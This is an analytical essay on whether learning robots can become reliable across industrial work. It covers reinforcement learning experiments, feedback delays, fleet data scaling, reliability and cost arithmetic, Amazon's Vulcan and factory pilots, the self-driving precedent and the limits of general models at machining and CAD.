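*GR-RL* (2025), from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, tackles a harder job, threading a shoelace through a series of eyelets. The lace is soft and the holes allow errors of only a few millimetres. Success rose in three stages:

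| Stage | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitating all demonstrations | 45.7% |
| Dropping the parts where the operator lost progress | 61.6% |
| Adding mirror-image copies of the data | 72.7% |
| Practising on the real robot | 83.3% |

Better use of the demonstrations added 27 of the 38 points, and practice added the other 11. For practice, the researchers first recorded 673 attempts by the existing policy, then updated the policy after every 12 new attempts. They tested the version from the tenth update, after about 120 new attempts.

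Random wrist movements would almost never put a lace through a hole, so the researchers instead varied the random noise that their policy gradually turns into a movement. A small extra network learned which noise to start from, which kept every trial movement close to those the policy was already likely to produce. The researchers still report that the policy's behaviour could drift and become unstable during practice.

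All three methods produce systems specialized for particular tasks. Springenberg told an interviewer that learning to press coffee better had not made the robot better at folding boxes. He called the method a repeatable recipe that engineers can apply to one job after another, and he expects some transfer between similar motions as the company scales it up. Training on more tasks has already made RECAP's value function better at predicting failure. It detected that the espresso machine's filter holder was at the wrong angle 30 or 40 steps before the attempt to insert it went wrong.

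The best 2026 result comes closer to the single system in the forecast. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) describes one policy shared by 16 two-armed robots, which practised eight tasks, including restocking groceries and jobs lasting three to five minutes. The policy learned from the robots' pooled attempts and operators' corrections, and reached an average success rate of 95%, with the largest gains on the long jobs. One set of weights can therefore improve at several jobs at once. But the robots had practised all eight tasks, so the result doesn't show that the policy would do well at a new one.

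*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends the pooling to 96 robots and removes two of the human contributions, new demonstrations and corrections. The robots start from Physical Intelligence's π0, adapted to a task, and improve it using their own attempts and the outcomes. This would greatly reduce the human work needed for practice, but robots still share a policy only with others on the same task.

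### Is industrial feedback objective and quick?

Each of these methods requires feedback on whether an attempt succeeded, and in every experiment that feedback came within minutes. The forecast's fifth premise is that nearly all industrial work provides feedback that quickly. The table compares the cable job with three others that a factory or its suppliers must also get right.

| Job | When the result is known | What else affects it | Can the robot retry the same case? |
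|---|---|---|---|
| Seating a plug | Within a second | Very little | Yes, after unplugging it |
| Welding a joint that must last | After years | Load, corrosion, the steel itself | No |
| Changing one step in making chips | After weeks | Hundreds of other steps | Only on a new batch |
| Repairing a pump with an unknown fault | After minutes or months | Several possible causes | No, because the repair changes the pump |

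A cracked weld or a latch that shakes loose on the road is objective evidence, but it arrives too late to be much use in training. Suppose 1 weld in 1,000 cracks within ten years and a new technique would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 95% confidence level, engineers would need about 47,000 welds made with each technique, and they would have to wait ten years for the results. By then they would probably have changed the steel or the product.

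The main limit in the chip process is the number of rounds. If a batch takes eight weeks, a factory can act on what it has learned about six times a year. Trying twenty variants in each round helps a lot, but the next twenty have to wait for the results. The self-driving engineer whose argument opened this discussion pointed out that even chip production eventually reaches yields above 90%. This shows that people can improve a process with slow feedback, but they use a great deal of theory and measurement as well as trial and error.

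Feedback on a repair can mislead even when it seems immediate. A technician who finds a pump vibrating may replace a bearing and realign the shaft in the same visit. If the vibration stops, nobody knows which action fixed it. With an intermittent fault, it may also be unclear whether the repair worked at all. If a fault appears at random about once every 30 days and the repair did nothing, the chance of seeing no fault for *t* days is e^(−t/30). That chance is still 72% after 10 days and takes 90 days to fall to 5%. Rewarding a robot when the pump restarts would therefore reinforce many useless repairs.

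### Feedback that nobody can replay

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, makes a broader version of this objection in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He argues that a task which a computer can check must also be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attempt it from exactly the same starting point. Coding qualifies because a company can give a thousand AI agents identical copies of a program with a missing feature. Ordering something from a website is just as easy to check, but Amazon would block a thousand bots trying the same checkout. Patel thought this was an underrated reason AI systems had improved more slowly at using computers than at coding. He expected them to catch up once they could build faithful copies of the websites.

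Nobody can make such copies of a business, an election or a court case, which are Patel's main examples. The results take months or years to arrive, and no one can go back and change a single decision to see whether it mattered. Patel argues that current models need vastly more examples than people do, so they will struggle wherever experience is scarce and cannot be repeated. His examples come from outside industry, but the pump presents the same problem, because the original fault is gone once a technician has opened it.

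When the interviewer raised the complaint that reinforcement learning gets too little information from a single result at the end of a task, Karol Hausman, Springenberg's colleague, replied that value functions are meant to solve this problem. They turn the final result into an estimate at every step, as in the example of the plug. This works for a three-minute espresso but doesn't help with the weld, because a value function can learn to predict cracks only from records of welds that cracked.

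A better reply is that people learn these jobs without waiting years to see whether their work lasts. Apprentice welders learn procedures that engineers worked out from earlier failures, and tests give them quick feedback on their joints. An X-ray or ultrasound scan can find pores and gaps within minutes, and bending a sample until it breaks shows whether the metal fused. Many of the procedures are already written down, and a robot could practise against the same tests. If the forecast only requires the system to do the work about as well as trained people, the system doesn't need feedback that those people never had.

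This reply preserves much of the premise, but the substitutes have to stay reliable when a policy is trained to score well on them. A robot rewarded for clean scans might learn to add extra heat, which closes the pores but leaves stresses in the metal that the scan can't detect. A person might make the same mistake, but reinforcement learning searches for such gaps far more persistently. Someone also has to invent the test. For a new material or an unfamiliar fault, the experience needed to justify a procedure doesn't exist yet, so Patel's point about scarce experience still applies.

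Patel suggests two ways around it. A model could build a simulation of what it has seen on the job and practise there, which brings back the problems of learned simulators. Or it could work on a problem for a week, gathering experience in its short-term context, and engineers could then train the underlying model to make the predictions that the experienced version would make. The second method needs no exact score for each step. It would suit a maintenance robot that gets to know one plant, provided the model learns the right things from the week, which the robot experiments so far have not tested.

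### Ten thousand robots

Scarce experience would matter less if enough robots were collecting it. Take the hypothetical fleet of 10,000 robots from the comparison of data sources again, this time with each robot working 16 hours a day for 300 days a year:

10,000 × 16 × 300 = 48,000,000 robot-hours a year.

Such a fleet would record 160,000 hours a day. On its first day it would pass the tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations used to train π∗0.6, and on its second day it would pass Generalist's 270,000 hours.

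Today's fleets of learning robots are much smaller. On the same schedule, the 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* would produce about 461,000 hours a year, or 1% of the total above. The number of robots across all companies that learn from their work is unknown, because the usual counts of industrial robots don't separate them from machines that repeat a program.

Hausman, like Levine, expects working robots to supply most of the data, at what he calls a negative cost, since customers pay for the work. The robots may still need a lot of human help. If people spend one minute per robot-hour judging attempts, resetting scenes and correcting mistakes, 48 million robot-hours require 800,000 hours of labour, or about 400 full-time jobs. Ten minutes per robot-hour would require about 4,000 jobs.

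As with the welding arm that repeats one path, the total also hides how much the hours resemble each other. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview many people from a few villages, and their formula gives a rough idea of its size. If *n* hours are spread evenly over *K* jobs, and hours from the same job have a correlation ρ, they are worth about as much as

n_eff = n / [1 + (n/K − 1)ρ]

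independent hours. With ρ = 0.01, which is only an illustration, 48 million hours on 10 jobs are worth about 1,000 independent hours. The same number spread over 1,000 jobs is worth about 100,000. When *n* is very large, the result approaches *K*/ρ, so running the same jobs for longer adds almost nothing. The formula is about estimating averages, and a neural network may get more or less out of repetition, but Physical Intelligence saw something similar. Hausman says that performance on the π∗0.6 tasks levelled off when the company simply collected more demonstrations in the same way.

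Repetition is still valuable for making one job reliable. If a problem like the stuck cardboard occurs once in 10,000 hours, a fleet that spends its year on 10 jobs will encounter it 480 times on each job where it can occur. A fleet of the same size spread over 1,000 jobs will encounter it about five times on each such job. A company trying to build one system for all of industry would need the second fleet, although the owner of a box-folding line would prefer the first. It is also unclear how to measure variety. Hausman points out that nobody knows how to compare ten ways of picking up one glass with one way of picking up ten glasses.

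How quickly such a fleet could appear depends on the growth in robot numbers. An estimate from the forum discussions of 2023 and 2024 puts the time constant τ at 2 to 3 years, in the formula

N(t) = N₀e^(t/τ).

That means growth of 40% to 65% a year, or a doubling every 1.4 to 2.1 years. Growing from 96 robots to 10,000 would take 9 to 14 years at those rates, though a company with a working product could build its first few thousand much faster. The total number of industrial robots has grown far more slowly, from about 4.3 million in operation in 2023 to 5 million in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics. That is about 8% a year, or a time constant of roughly 13 years. For the forum's figure to hold, learning robots would have to spread several times faster than programmed ones. They would also have to spread into new kinds of work for their data to become more varied.

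## From a successful demonstration to factory reliability

Learning robots can spread into new kinds of work only if factories can rely on them, and a success rate that looks excellent in a demonstration may be too low for a production line. Suppose a robot tries to plug in a cable every 60 seconds and succeeds 99% of the time. In an eight-hour shift, it makes 480 attempts and fails 4.8 times on average. At a 99.9% success rate, it fails about once every two shifts. Its chance of finishing a shift without a failure is less than 1% at a 99% success rate (0.99⁴⁸⁰) and about 62% at 99.9%.

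### How errors compound

Errors also add up within a single product. If a job has *n* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. A twenty-step job therefore succeeds about 82% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and about 98% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable.

Counting failures makes such differences easier to see. Raising a success rate from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but removes nine failures in ten. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that helps Amazon's Robin arms choose which parcel to take from a pile. In one comparison, according to BTW Media's *Amazon Robotics at one million machines*, the model raised the success rate from 95.0% to 96.2%, which cut failures by nearly a quarter.

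In practice, errors are rarely independent. *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025) reports on a robot that stocked supermarket shelves, placing 724 objects over 70 tasks with more than 98% success per object. If the rate had been exactly 98% and the errors independent, the robot would have been expected to complete about 81% of the tasks, but it completed 87%. One reason is that several failures sometimes fell in the same task, so they spoiled fewer tasks than they would have if spread evenly. Of the nine unsuccessful tasks, one failed completely and needed a person, and eight were partial failures, mostly because of slightly inaccurate placements.

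Recovery changes the arithmetic even more. If a step goes wrong with probability *f* and the robot corrects a share *r* of its errors, the step succeeds with probability

1 − f(1 − r).

With an error rate *f* of 1% and a correction rate *r* of 90%, the success rate is 99.9%. Correcting nine in ten errors therefore improves reliability as much as making one-tenth as many. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a robot from Dyna Robotics that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention. Its success rate was 99.4%, so about five folds were bad. But a robot can correct only the errors it detects, so a product could still ship with a half-seated latch.

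### What a good part costs

Some failures are far more disruptive than others. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) describes another Amazon picking system, in which the arm can try again if it fails to lift an item and leaves it undamaged in its container. But a dropped item may get in the way of other robots until a person removes it, and picking two items at once causes errors in later steps.

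A simple formula for the cost of each good part brings speed, interventions and scrap together:

C = [Kτ + q(Ld + wh) + sM] / (1 − s).

*K* is the robot's hourly cost, and τ is the average time per attempt, including the robot's own retries. A share *q* of attempts needs a person, who earns *w* an hour and spends *h* hours on the problem. Meanwhile, equipment that costs *L* an hour stands idle for *d* hours. A share *s* of attempts ruins a part worth *M*, and the formula assumes all other parts end up good.

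The table uses invented but plausible values. The robot costs $30 an hour and takes a minute per attempt. A worker earns $40 an hour and needs ten minutes to fix a problem. One attempt in 1,000 ruins a $200 part, and a stopped production line costs $3,000 an hour.

| Situation | Cost per good part |
|---|---|
| One attempt in 100 stops the whole line | $5.77 |
| The robot corrects nine of those ten errors itself, in 10 seconds each | $1.21 |
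| It does the same but works at half speed | $1.71 |
| One attempt in 100 stops only the robot, because spare parts keep the line running | $0.82 |
| A worker does the job at the same speed, with the same scrap and no stoppages | $0.87 |

At the same 99% success rate, the cost per part is $5.77 on one line and $0.82 on another. Halving the robot's speed adds only 50 cents, much less than the cost of frequent stoppages. This helps explain why companies have used learning robots in warehouses sooner than in the middle of assembly lines. In a warehouse, a person can deal with a rejected item later.

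### Amazon's Vulcan

Vulcan, an Amazon robot that puts goods into fabric shelves and takes them out, has an unusually detailed public record. In *Stow*, Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025) analysed 100,000 of its attempts to put items on shelves in a working warehouse. They work for Amazon, but human observers checked every outcome. The robot succeeded in 85.9% of attempts. In another 9.3%, it kept hold of the item and sent it back for a later try. The remaining 4.8% were defects, mostly items that fell on the floor, and 0.24% of all attempts damaged something.

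By these counts, Vulcan succeeds 86% of the time, avoids defects 95% of the time and avoids damage 99.8% of the time, and a company could truthfully advertise any of these figures. From interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimate that warehouse robots such as Vulcan are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. Amazon's data support a figure above 99% only if reliability means not damaging the goods.

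In March 2025 Vulcan stowed 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor stowed 243. If its success rate was the same that month, it made about 261 attempts an hour and caused about 13 defects, or one roughly every five minutes. Not all of the defects stopped the robot, but people had to fix them. The forecast requires a system that people don't regularly have to rescue. Vulcan was nearly as fast as a person but had not reached that level of reliability.

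Much of the difficulty comes from contact with other goods. Vulcan succeeded 91% of the time when there was already room for an item, but only 67% of the time when it had to push other goods aside. At the recorded cycle times, that is about 290 successful items an hour for the easier cases and 156 for the harder ones, excluding the time needed to change shelves.

Vulcan's planning software chooses moves by estimating the number of items per hour it would have stowed after each one:

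p(N + 1)/(T + t₁) + (1 − p)N/(T + t₀),

where the robot has stowed *N* items in *T* hours, *p* is the chance that the move works, and t₁ and t₀ are the times a success and a failure would take. Estimating *p* and the times with models trained on past attempts raised the stowing rate by about 7%. But this formula counts a failure only by the time it takes, so it treats a dropped jar and a harmless retry of the same length alike. The cost per good part would treat them very differently, and Hudson and colleagues themselves say that damage must stay very rare for the system to be commercially viable.

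A picking robot's success rate depends heavily on whether the company counts the requests the robot didn't attempt. According to BTW Media, Amazon gave a picking version of Vulcan 6,561 requests between January and March 2025. The robot tried 5,157 extractions and succeeded in 4,690, which is 90.9% of its attempts but 71.5% of all requests. For many of the requests it didn't attempt, its software found no safe way to pick the item, and people took over. Refusing a risky pick is sensible, but it leaves the hardest items to people. It can also mean another trip for the whole shelf, as Huxiu points out.

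Amazon built the whole stowing process around what its Vulcan robots could do. A person checks each item, keeps back unsuitable ones such as liquids, and places the rest on a conveyor that feeds three robots. A separate machine pulls aside the elastic bands across the shelves. The gripper has conveyor belts for fingers and a thin metal plank for moving goods. Hudson and colleagues say they preferred several specialised machines to fewer general ones because each could be more reliable and they could work in parallel. Specialised machines would fit the forecast if one model ran them all, but Vulcan uses several separately trained models along with movements that engineers designed.

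*Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016) reports that the best robot in the 2015 contest handled about 30 items an hour and failed 16% of the time, while a person could handle about 400 an hour. Ten years later, Vulcan does a different and harder job about seven times as fast as that robot, but still fails on 14% of attempts. Most of its failures are now harmless, which the success rate alone doesn't show.

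Vulcan had finished its pilot and was ready for beta testing in May 2025, according to Amazon Science's *How Amazon’s Vulcan robots use touch to plan and execute motions*. In October 2026 Scott Dresser, the head of Amazon's robotics business, said that the company had more than a million robots but only a few thousand arms that pick up goods or parcels. Huxiu reports that Amazon expects to more than double the number of arms during 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027. Aaron Parness, who leads the Vulcan team, said "I don’t believe in 100% automation," according to Barchart's *Amazon robot can feel what it touches*.

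Not every robot that is demonstrated reaches reliable use. Amazon introduced Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, in October 2025. An update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) says that Amazon had stopped using it by 25 February 2026. According to TechRadar's *Amazon cans a major warehouse robotics project*, Amazon later described Blue Jay as a prototype, which its first announcements had not made clear.

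### Factories, and who did the measuring

Figure's humanoid robots loaded sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that they loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours. The targets were an 84-second cycle, all three parts correctly placed in more than 99% of cycles, and no human interventions during a shift. A ten-hour shift fits about 430 cycles, so a robot that succeeded in 99% of them would still misplace parts in about four. To meet the intervention target as well, it would have to correct those errors itself.

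BMW's pilot of Figure's humanoid robots involved two robots, according to the trade magazine Assembly (2025). Figure's account in the Miami Herald says they met the goals for accuracy and cycle time. The company's totals imply about 30,000 cycles, or one every 150 seconds of runtime, which is slower than the target, but the runtime may include waiting for the line. BMW judged the trial good enough to extend humanoid testing to Germany, though with another maker's robot, Hexagon's AEON (The Truth About Cars, *BMW Expands Implementation Of Humanoid Robots*).

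The job closest to plugging in a cable is at CATL, a Chinese battery maker, whose humanoid Xiaomo connects flexible wiring to battery packs. *Assembly* reports a success rate above 99%, cycle times like those of skilled workers and nearly three times their daily workload. If the cycle times are the same, the extra output must come mainly from longer hours. Monika's *CATL brings humanoid robots onto battery lines in scale manufacturing* traces the story to a CATL press release of 18 December 2025. A 99% success rate could mean several stoppages in a shift or almost none, depending on how often Xiaomo corrects its own errors.

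Skild AI is trying to bring a more general model into factories. It announced in 2026 that the model would run robots on Foxconn's assembly lines in Houston, which build server racks for NVIDIA. The Indian Express' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines* calls this an early commercial deployment but reports no success rates. Skild also plans to put its software on robots from ABB and Universal Robots, whose many installed machines could supply training data.

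Generalist's *GEN-1* (April 2026) reports an average success rate of 99% on selected tasks, compared with 64% for the earlier GEN-0 model and 19% without pretraining. Each task needed about an hour of robot data. The model had trained on half a million hours of recordings from devices that people wore while they worked, so it had to learn both how to control the robot and how to do the task from that hour of data. This is strong evidence that broad pretraining can make a robot reliable at simple jobs with little extra data.

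The same model, GEN-1, packed blocks 1,800 times in a row without human help. A robot with an independent 1% chance of needing help each time would almost never manage that, so GEN-1 must either be much better than 99% at this job or correct most of its mistakes. It also folds a box in about 12 seconds. At that speed it could fold about 2,400 boxes in an eight-hour shift, and a 1% failure rate would spoil about 24 of them. Generalist acknowledges that some jobs need higher success rates and that the model hasn't reached 99% on every task it has tried. The company also warns that the model's improvised recoveries can be a liability, since a customer may not want a robot to do things nobody asked for.

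A customer's own trial went less well. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Siemens adapted Physical Intelligence's π0.5 to one job at its factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot had to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and tuck it into a box beside the product, low enough for the lid to close.

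The team first practised in a laboratory, then had about two weeks at the factory. It collected 2,535 demonstrations, about 10 hours in all, beginning with a few bags in easy positions and gradually making the pile more realistic. Engineers fixed the box and bin in place and added lights. They also changed the task because the model had no memory and handled repeated motions poorly. Instead of shaking the bag to settle its contents, as people do, the robot lifted it and let gravity do some of the settling.

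The final success rates "did not meet expectations". Siemens doesn't give them, but its breakdown of errors would fit 13 failures among about 30 bags in each of the two realistic trials, which would be a success rate a little under 60%. In 65% of the failures, some of the contents stayed on top of the product. In 23%, the robot picked up more than one bag. Many errors began with a poor camera view, which more training on the same images would not fix. The trial doesn't disprove Generalist's figures, because the model was older than GEN-1 and the task was awkward, but it shows what can happen when the factory chooses the task and scores the results.

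| Robot | Who measured its performance | What people arranged for it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulcan | Amazon, its maker and user | Screened items, a special gripper, a separate machine for the bands |
| Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads lorries and containers | Roboticists' estimates in interviews, over 99% | A single type of load, cardboard boxes, and a worker to bring it into position |
| Xiaomo | CATL, its user | A dedicated battery-pack line |
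| Figure 02 at BMW | Figure, its maker | One loading job at a fixed welding station |
| GEN-1 | Generalist, its maker | Selected tasks, with an hour of robot data for each |
| π0.5 at Siemens | Siemens, its user | Fixed box and bin, extra lights, a simplified motion |

The most established robots in the table, Vulcan and Stretch, are purpose-built. Rivière and Denain find the same pattern across the industry. Pretrained models now lead on the hardest manipulation tasks, but most tasks with real commercial use are simpler, and purpose-built systems already do them well. Evidence that one general model can keep several different factory jobs running month after month would support the forecast much more directly.

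### The precedent of self-driving cars

Driverless cars performed impressively in demonstrations long before they had customers. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in a race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency. By the end of 2010, a Google team had completed ten chosen 100-mile routes in California without a person taking over. In October 2015, one of its cars drove a blind man through Austin with no one else in the vehicle. The project, by then called Waymo, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, about ten years after it completed the California routes.

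Waymo's reports to California's regulator show some of the progress in between. Its test drivers took over about once every 1,200 miles in 2015, every 5,100 in 2016, every 5,600 in 2017 and every 11,000 in 2018. Takeovers per mile fell about ninefold in three years, although the rate hardly changed in 2017. Companies have some freedom over which takeovers they report, and most takeovers would not have ended in a crash. But American drivers cover roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so cars that needed help every 11,000 miles were still far from proven safe without a test driver.

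By January 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a driver. The company's own researchers compared them with human drivers in the same areas and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The cars had not driven enough miles to compare deaths with any confidence. The service grew from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 400,000 in early February 2026, in six metropolitan areas. Rivière and Denain describe self-driving cars as widely deployed by then, but still confined to certain areas and sometimes monitored by humans.

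One reading of this history is that the last errors take the longest to fix, and that robots now succeeding 99% of the time may be a decade from dependable work. The other is that part of that decade went into inventing methods that robots already have. Early self-driving cars relied heavily on rules that engineers wrote by hand, and over the following years trained neural networks took over more of the work of recognising objects, predicting what other road users would do and choosing how to drive.

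Each reading explains a different part of the record. Neural networks were good at recognising images by 2015, yet Waymo still needed five more years to go from one ride to a small public service. That supports the slow reading for any single job. The rapid growth came afterwards, and it mostly shows how quickly a company can add cars and cities once the driving works. A robot maker could expect similar growth from one warehouse to the next, but from one trade to another only if the trades have as much in common as driving in Phoenix and driving in Los Angeles.

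Factories have some clear advantages over roads. Their owners can fence off a robot, keep the lighting constant and keep strangers out. When a robot arm runs into a problem, it can usually stop safely, unlike a car on a motorway, although stopping in the middle of a weld or a chemical process may ruin the product. Driverless vehicles also came into use sooner where owners controlled the site. Komatsu put driverless trucks to work in a mine in 2008, twelve years before Waymo's public service, and mines now use thousands of them.

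However, Rivière and Denain point out that handling parts leaves less room for error than driving. The variety of industrial work is probably an even bigger obstacle. A driverless car does one job with one set of controls, so every mile is practice for the same skill, while a general industrial system would have to become reliable at thousands of jobs that fail in different ways.

Failures also become harder to learn from as they get rarer. Suppose engineers want to see 100 failures of a one-minute job before they improve the policy. They need about 170 robot-hours when the success rate is 99%, 1,700 at 99.9% and 17,000 at 99.99%. Even the hypothetical fleet of 10,000 robots, divided equally among 100,000 jobs, would give each job only 480 robot-hours a year, too few to collect 100 failures at 99.9%. A single system could still become reliable at all the jobs if correcting a mistake in one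 prevented mistakes in others. However, practice on one job did not make Physical Intelligence's robots better at another.

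## Which industrial tasks are still out of reach, and why

The number of tasks one system would have to learn depends on how finely the work is divided. The US Department of Labor's O*NET database describes about 900 occupations in roughly 19,000 short task statements. About a third of those occupations are in production, construction, mining, repair, transport or engineering, so perhaps 6,000 of the statements describe industrial tasks. A model that could do 99% of those tasks would still leave about 60 to people.

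That count is only a rough guide. Many occupations share similar tasks, and O*NET groups its statements into about 2,000 broader activities. But a single statement can also cover very different work. One statement for industrial machinery mechanics, about repairing or replacing broken machine parts, covers both a torn conveyor belt and a cracked gearbox in a paper mill.

| Type of work | Example | Position in late 2026 |
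|---|---|---|
| Moving goods | Unloading boxes from a container | Robots do this commercially for some loads |
| Assembly | Plugging cables into a battery pack | Learning robots do single jobs on prepared lines |
| Machining | Cutting a valve stem from a brass rod | Machines cut automatically, but people usually plan and set up new jobs |
| Process control | Keeping a distillation column stable | Automatic controllers handle normal running, and people handle most upsets |
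| Construction | Wiring a half-built house | Specialised robots do single steps, such as bricklaying |
| Maintenance and repair | Finding out why a pump vibrates | Robots and drones inspect, and people do most repairs |
| Engineering and planning | Designing a bracket | General models can draw many parts, and engineers check them |

AI has advanced furthest in process control, which requires the least dexterity. In 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a reinforcement learning controller run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. But the controller had learned to run only that column, and a plant operator's hardest work comes outside normal operation, such as when restarting the plant after a power cut.

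Construction is at the other extreme, because the site changes every day. Rivière and Denain point out that a builder can't arrange a site around robots the way a warehouse owner can arrange a warehouse. They also report the view that factories have already automated the repetitive work and left the thinking to people, so there are few jobs where dexterity is the bottleneck. If that is right, better robot hands would be worth less to manufacturers than enthusiasts expect. The forecast would still require better hands, because it covers those few jobs too.

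### Epoch's ratings

In their February 2026 survey for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain rated individual tasks on a five-level scale:

1. **Early research stage:** robots have shown only fragments of the task.
2. **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown some of the skills, under severe constraints.
3. **Validated in lab:** robots have most of the skills and are reasonably reliable in controlled conditions.
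4. **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in real use, but only in a few places or roles.
5. **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially and have proved their value.

Picking up goods of varying weight and fragility reached the top level, thanks to warehouse robots such as Vulcan. The other four industrial tasks did not get beyond the laboratory stage.

| Task | Rating | Best evidence at the time |
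|---|---|---|
| Connect three kinds of cable inside a PC case so that the computer starts | Significant limits in lab | A robot plugged cables into a computer's easily reached front panel |
| Assemble an unfamiliar piece of flat-pack furniture in at most four times a person's time | Early research stage | A robot positioned one type of plank, and a person did all the screwing |
| Insert unfamiliar keys, straws or cards into their receptacles | Significant limits in lab | A robot used a key about five times more slowly than a person, with no test on other locks |
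| Sort mixed parcels on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | Figure's humanoid was about 95% accurate in an uncut one-hour video, at a quarter of a worker's speed |

The PC task is hard because, inside the case, the gripper blocks the camera and the cable has to go around other parts. One laboratory robot inserted four types of rigid connector without a failure, taking 27 seconds for each, but it had a clear view and plenty of room.

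In May, the robotics start-up Genesis AI (2026) released a video of a robot arranging loose wires into a harness, the kind of bundle that runs through a car or a washing machine. This is relevant to the PC task because wires twist and sag. Genesis chose what to film and gave no success rate, so the video is evidence that the robot can do the job at least once, on a bench the company had prepared.

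Furniture assembly is hard for robots because of the length of the job as well as the screws. *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* (2026), from the newsletter Understanding AI, notes that the most impressive demonstrations cover jobs that take a person a few minutes, while assembling kitchen cabinets takes hours. A robot will have trouble with a long assembly job if it can't remember which bolts it left loose an hour earlier. Physical Intelligence's latest model at that time could remember up to 15 minutes of its own work, by summarising earlier observations as text. In August, Skild said its model could learn tasks of up to ten minutes from one video.

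Planning the construction is a separate difficulty. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* (2026) reports that agents built on some of the strongest language models of March 2026 failed the hard problems in BuilderBench, a set of simulated building tasks. The researchers suspect that the agents explore too little, both in physical experiments and in reasoning. Those models predate GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

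The parcel task is the closest to regular use. Amazon's Robin arms already do a simpler version of it at scale with suction cups.

### The robot "Olympics"

Much of the evidence on small objects comes from a challenge designed by the roboticist Benjie Holson, not by the robot companies. In September 2025 he published 15 chores for robots, sorted into bronze, silver and gold levels. They included using a key, turning a sock inside out and cleaning a greasy pan. He expected it to be a year or more before robots could do the hardest ones.

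Physical Intelligence completed most of these tasks within about three months. The company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%, or 72% with credit for partly finished attempts. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new robot data. The company also adapted an ordinary vision-language model without robot pretraining, and that model never completed a task. Pretraining on robot data was therefore essential, as it was in the experiments with human video.

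A 52% success rate is too low for a production line, and the robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. But the result is still evidence against the sceptics' view, because Holson had chosen chores that were beyond the methods of the day. The robot failed two gold-level tasks for purely mechanical reasons. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool.

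In January 2026 Holson set harder tasks, such as hammering a nail, catching an egg and making a bed. By late summer, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of them. In the September test in 30 homes, Figure's humanoid made beds in two thirds of its attempts, but Figure set the rules. Hammering a nail is the most industrial of the three tasks, and it requires a robot to use a tool, handle a sudden impact and hit a target a few millimetres wide.

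### A brass part on paper

Machining tests a different ability, because someone has to work out how to make the part before touching the machine. In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (2025), Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher who has machined prototype parts for rocket engines, asked general models to plan the machining of a small brass part. The part was long and thin, with flat faces, threads and a hole drilled through it sideways. The models had to describe every step on a standard computer-controlled lathe and milling machine, a job most machinists would consider routine.

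Most of the models failed before they reached the machining. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models overlooked the flat faces or described holes that did not exist. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the main features in about one attempt in four, so Karvonen could examine its physical reasoning. Its plans had two serious faults.

One mistake was in how to hold the part. Gemini often proposed clamping one end, cutting some features, then turning the whole clamp 90 degrees to drill the sideways hole. But the hole was in the clamped end, so turning the clamp would not expose it.

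The other was about bending. A rod of length *L* and diameter *d*, held at one end and pushed sideways at the other with force *F*, bends by

δ = FL³ / (3EI), where I = πd⁴/64,

and *E* measures the stiffness of the metal. The finished part was about 4.8 millimetres thick and more than ten times as long. A brass rod of that thickness and exactly ten times as long bends by about 0.3 millimetres under a force of 20 newtons, far too much for accurate work.

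Textbooks recommend taking several light cuts or supporting the free end with a tailstock, but the tailstock's pressure can bow a thin part made of soft brass. Karvonen would instead start with a bar four times as thick and cut it to the final diameter in one deep pass. Because stiffness grows with the fourth power of the diameter, the uncut bar is 256 times as stiff as the finished rod, and it supports the metal right next to the tool. Karvonen learned such tricks from mentors, and Gemini never proposed this one.

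OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released the same month, reportedly had almost good enough vision for the part but still failed at the physical reasoning. It is unclear how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do on the same part. Even with a good plan, a machinist still has to choose tools, mount the metal and listen for vibration.

### What Astra can design

General models have improved quickly at drawing parts, but no one has shown them improving nearly as fast at making parts. *BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested computer-aided design with 17,900 short programs, each generating an industrial part such as a gear, spring or drill bit. Models had to write such a program from pictures of a part, edit an existing program, and answer questions about the designs.

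In the May 2026 tests, models often got the outer shape roughly right and the engineering wrong. They misread dimensions, or built a twisted shape by stretching a flat outline. One of the benchmark's measures explains why a design can look better than it is. It divides the volume that two shapes share by the volume that they cover together. If a shaft should be 10 millimetres thick and the model makes it 10.1, the score is

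10² / 10.1² ≈ 98%,

yet the shaft won't slide into a bearing made for the correct size.

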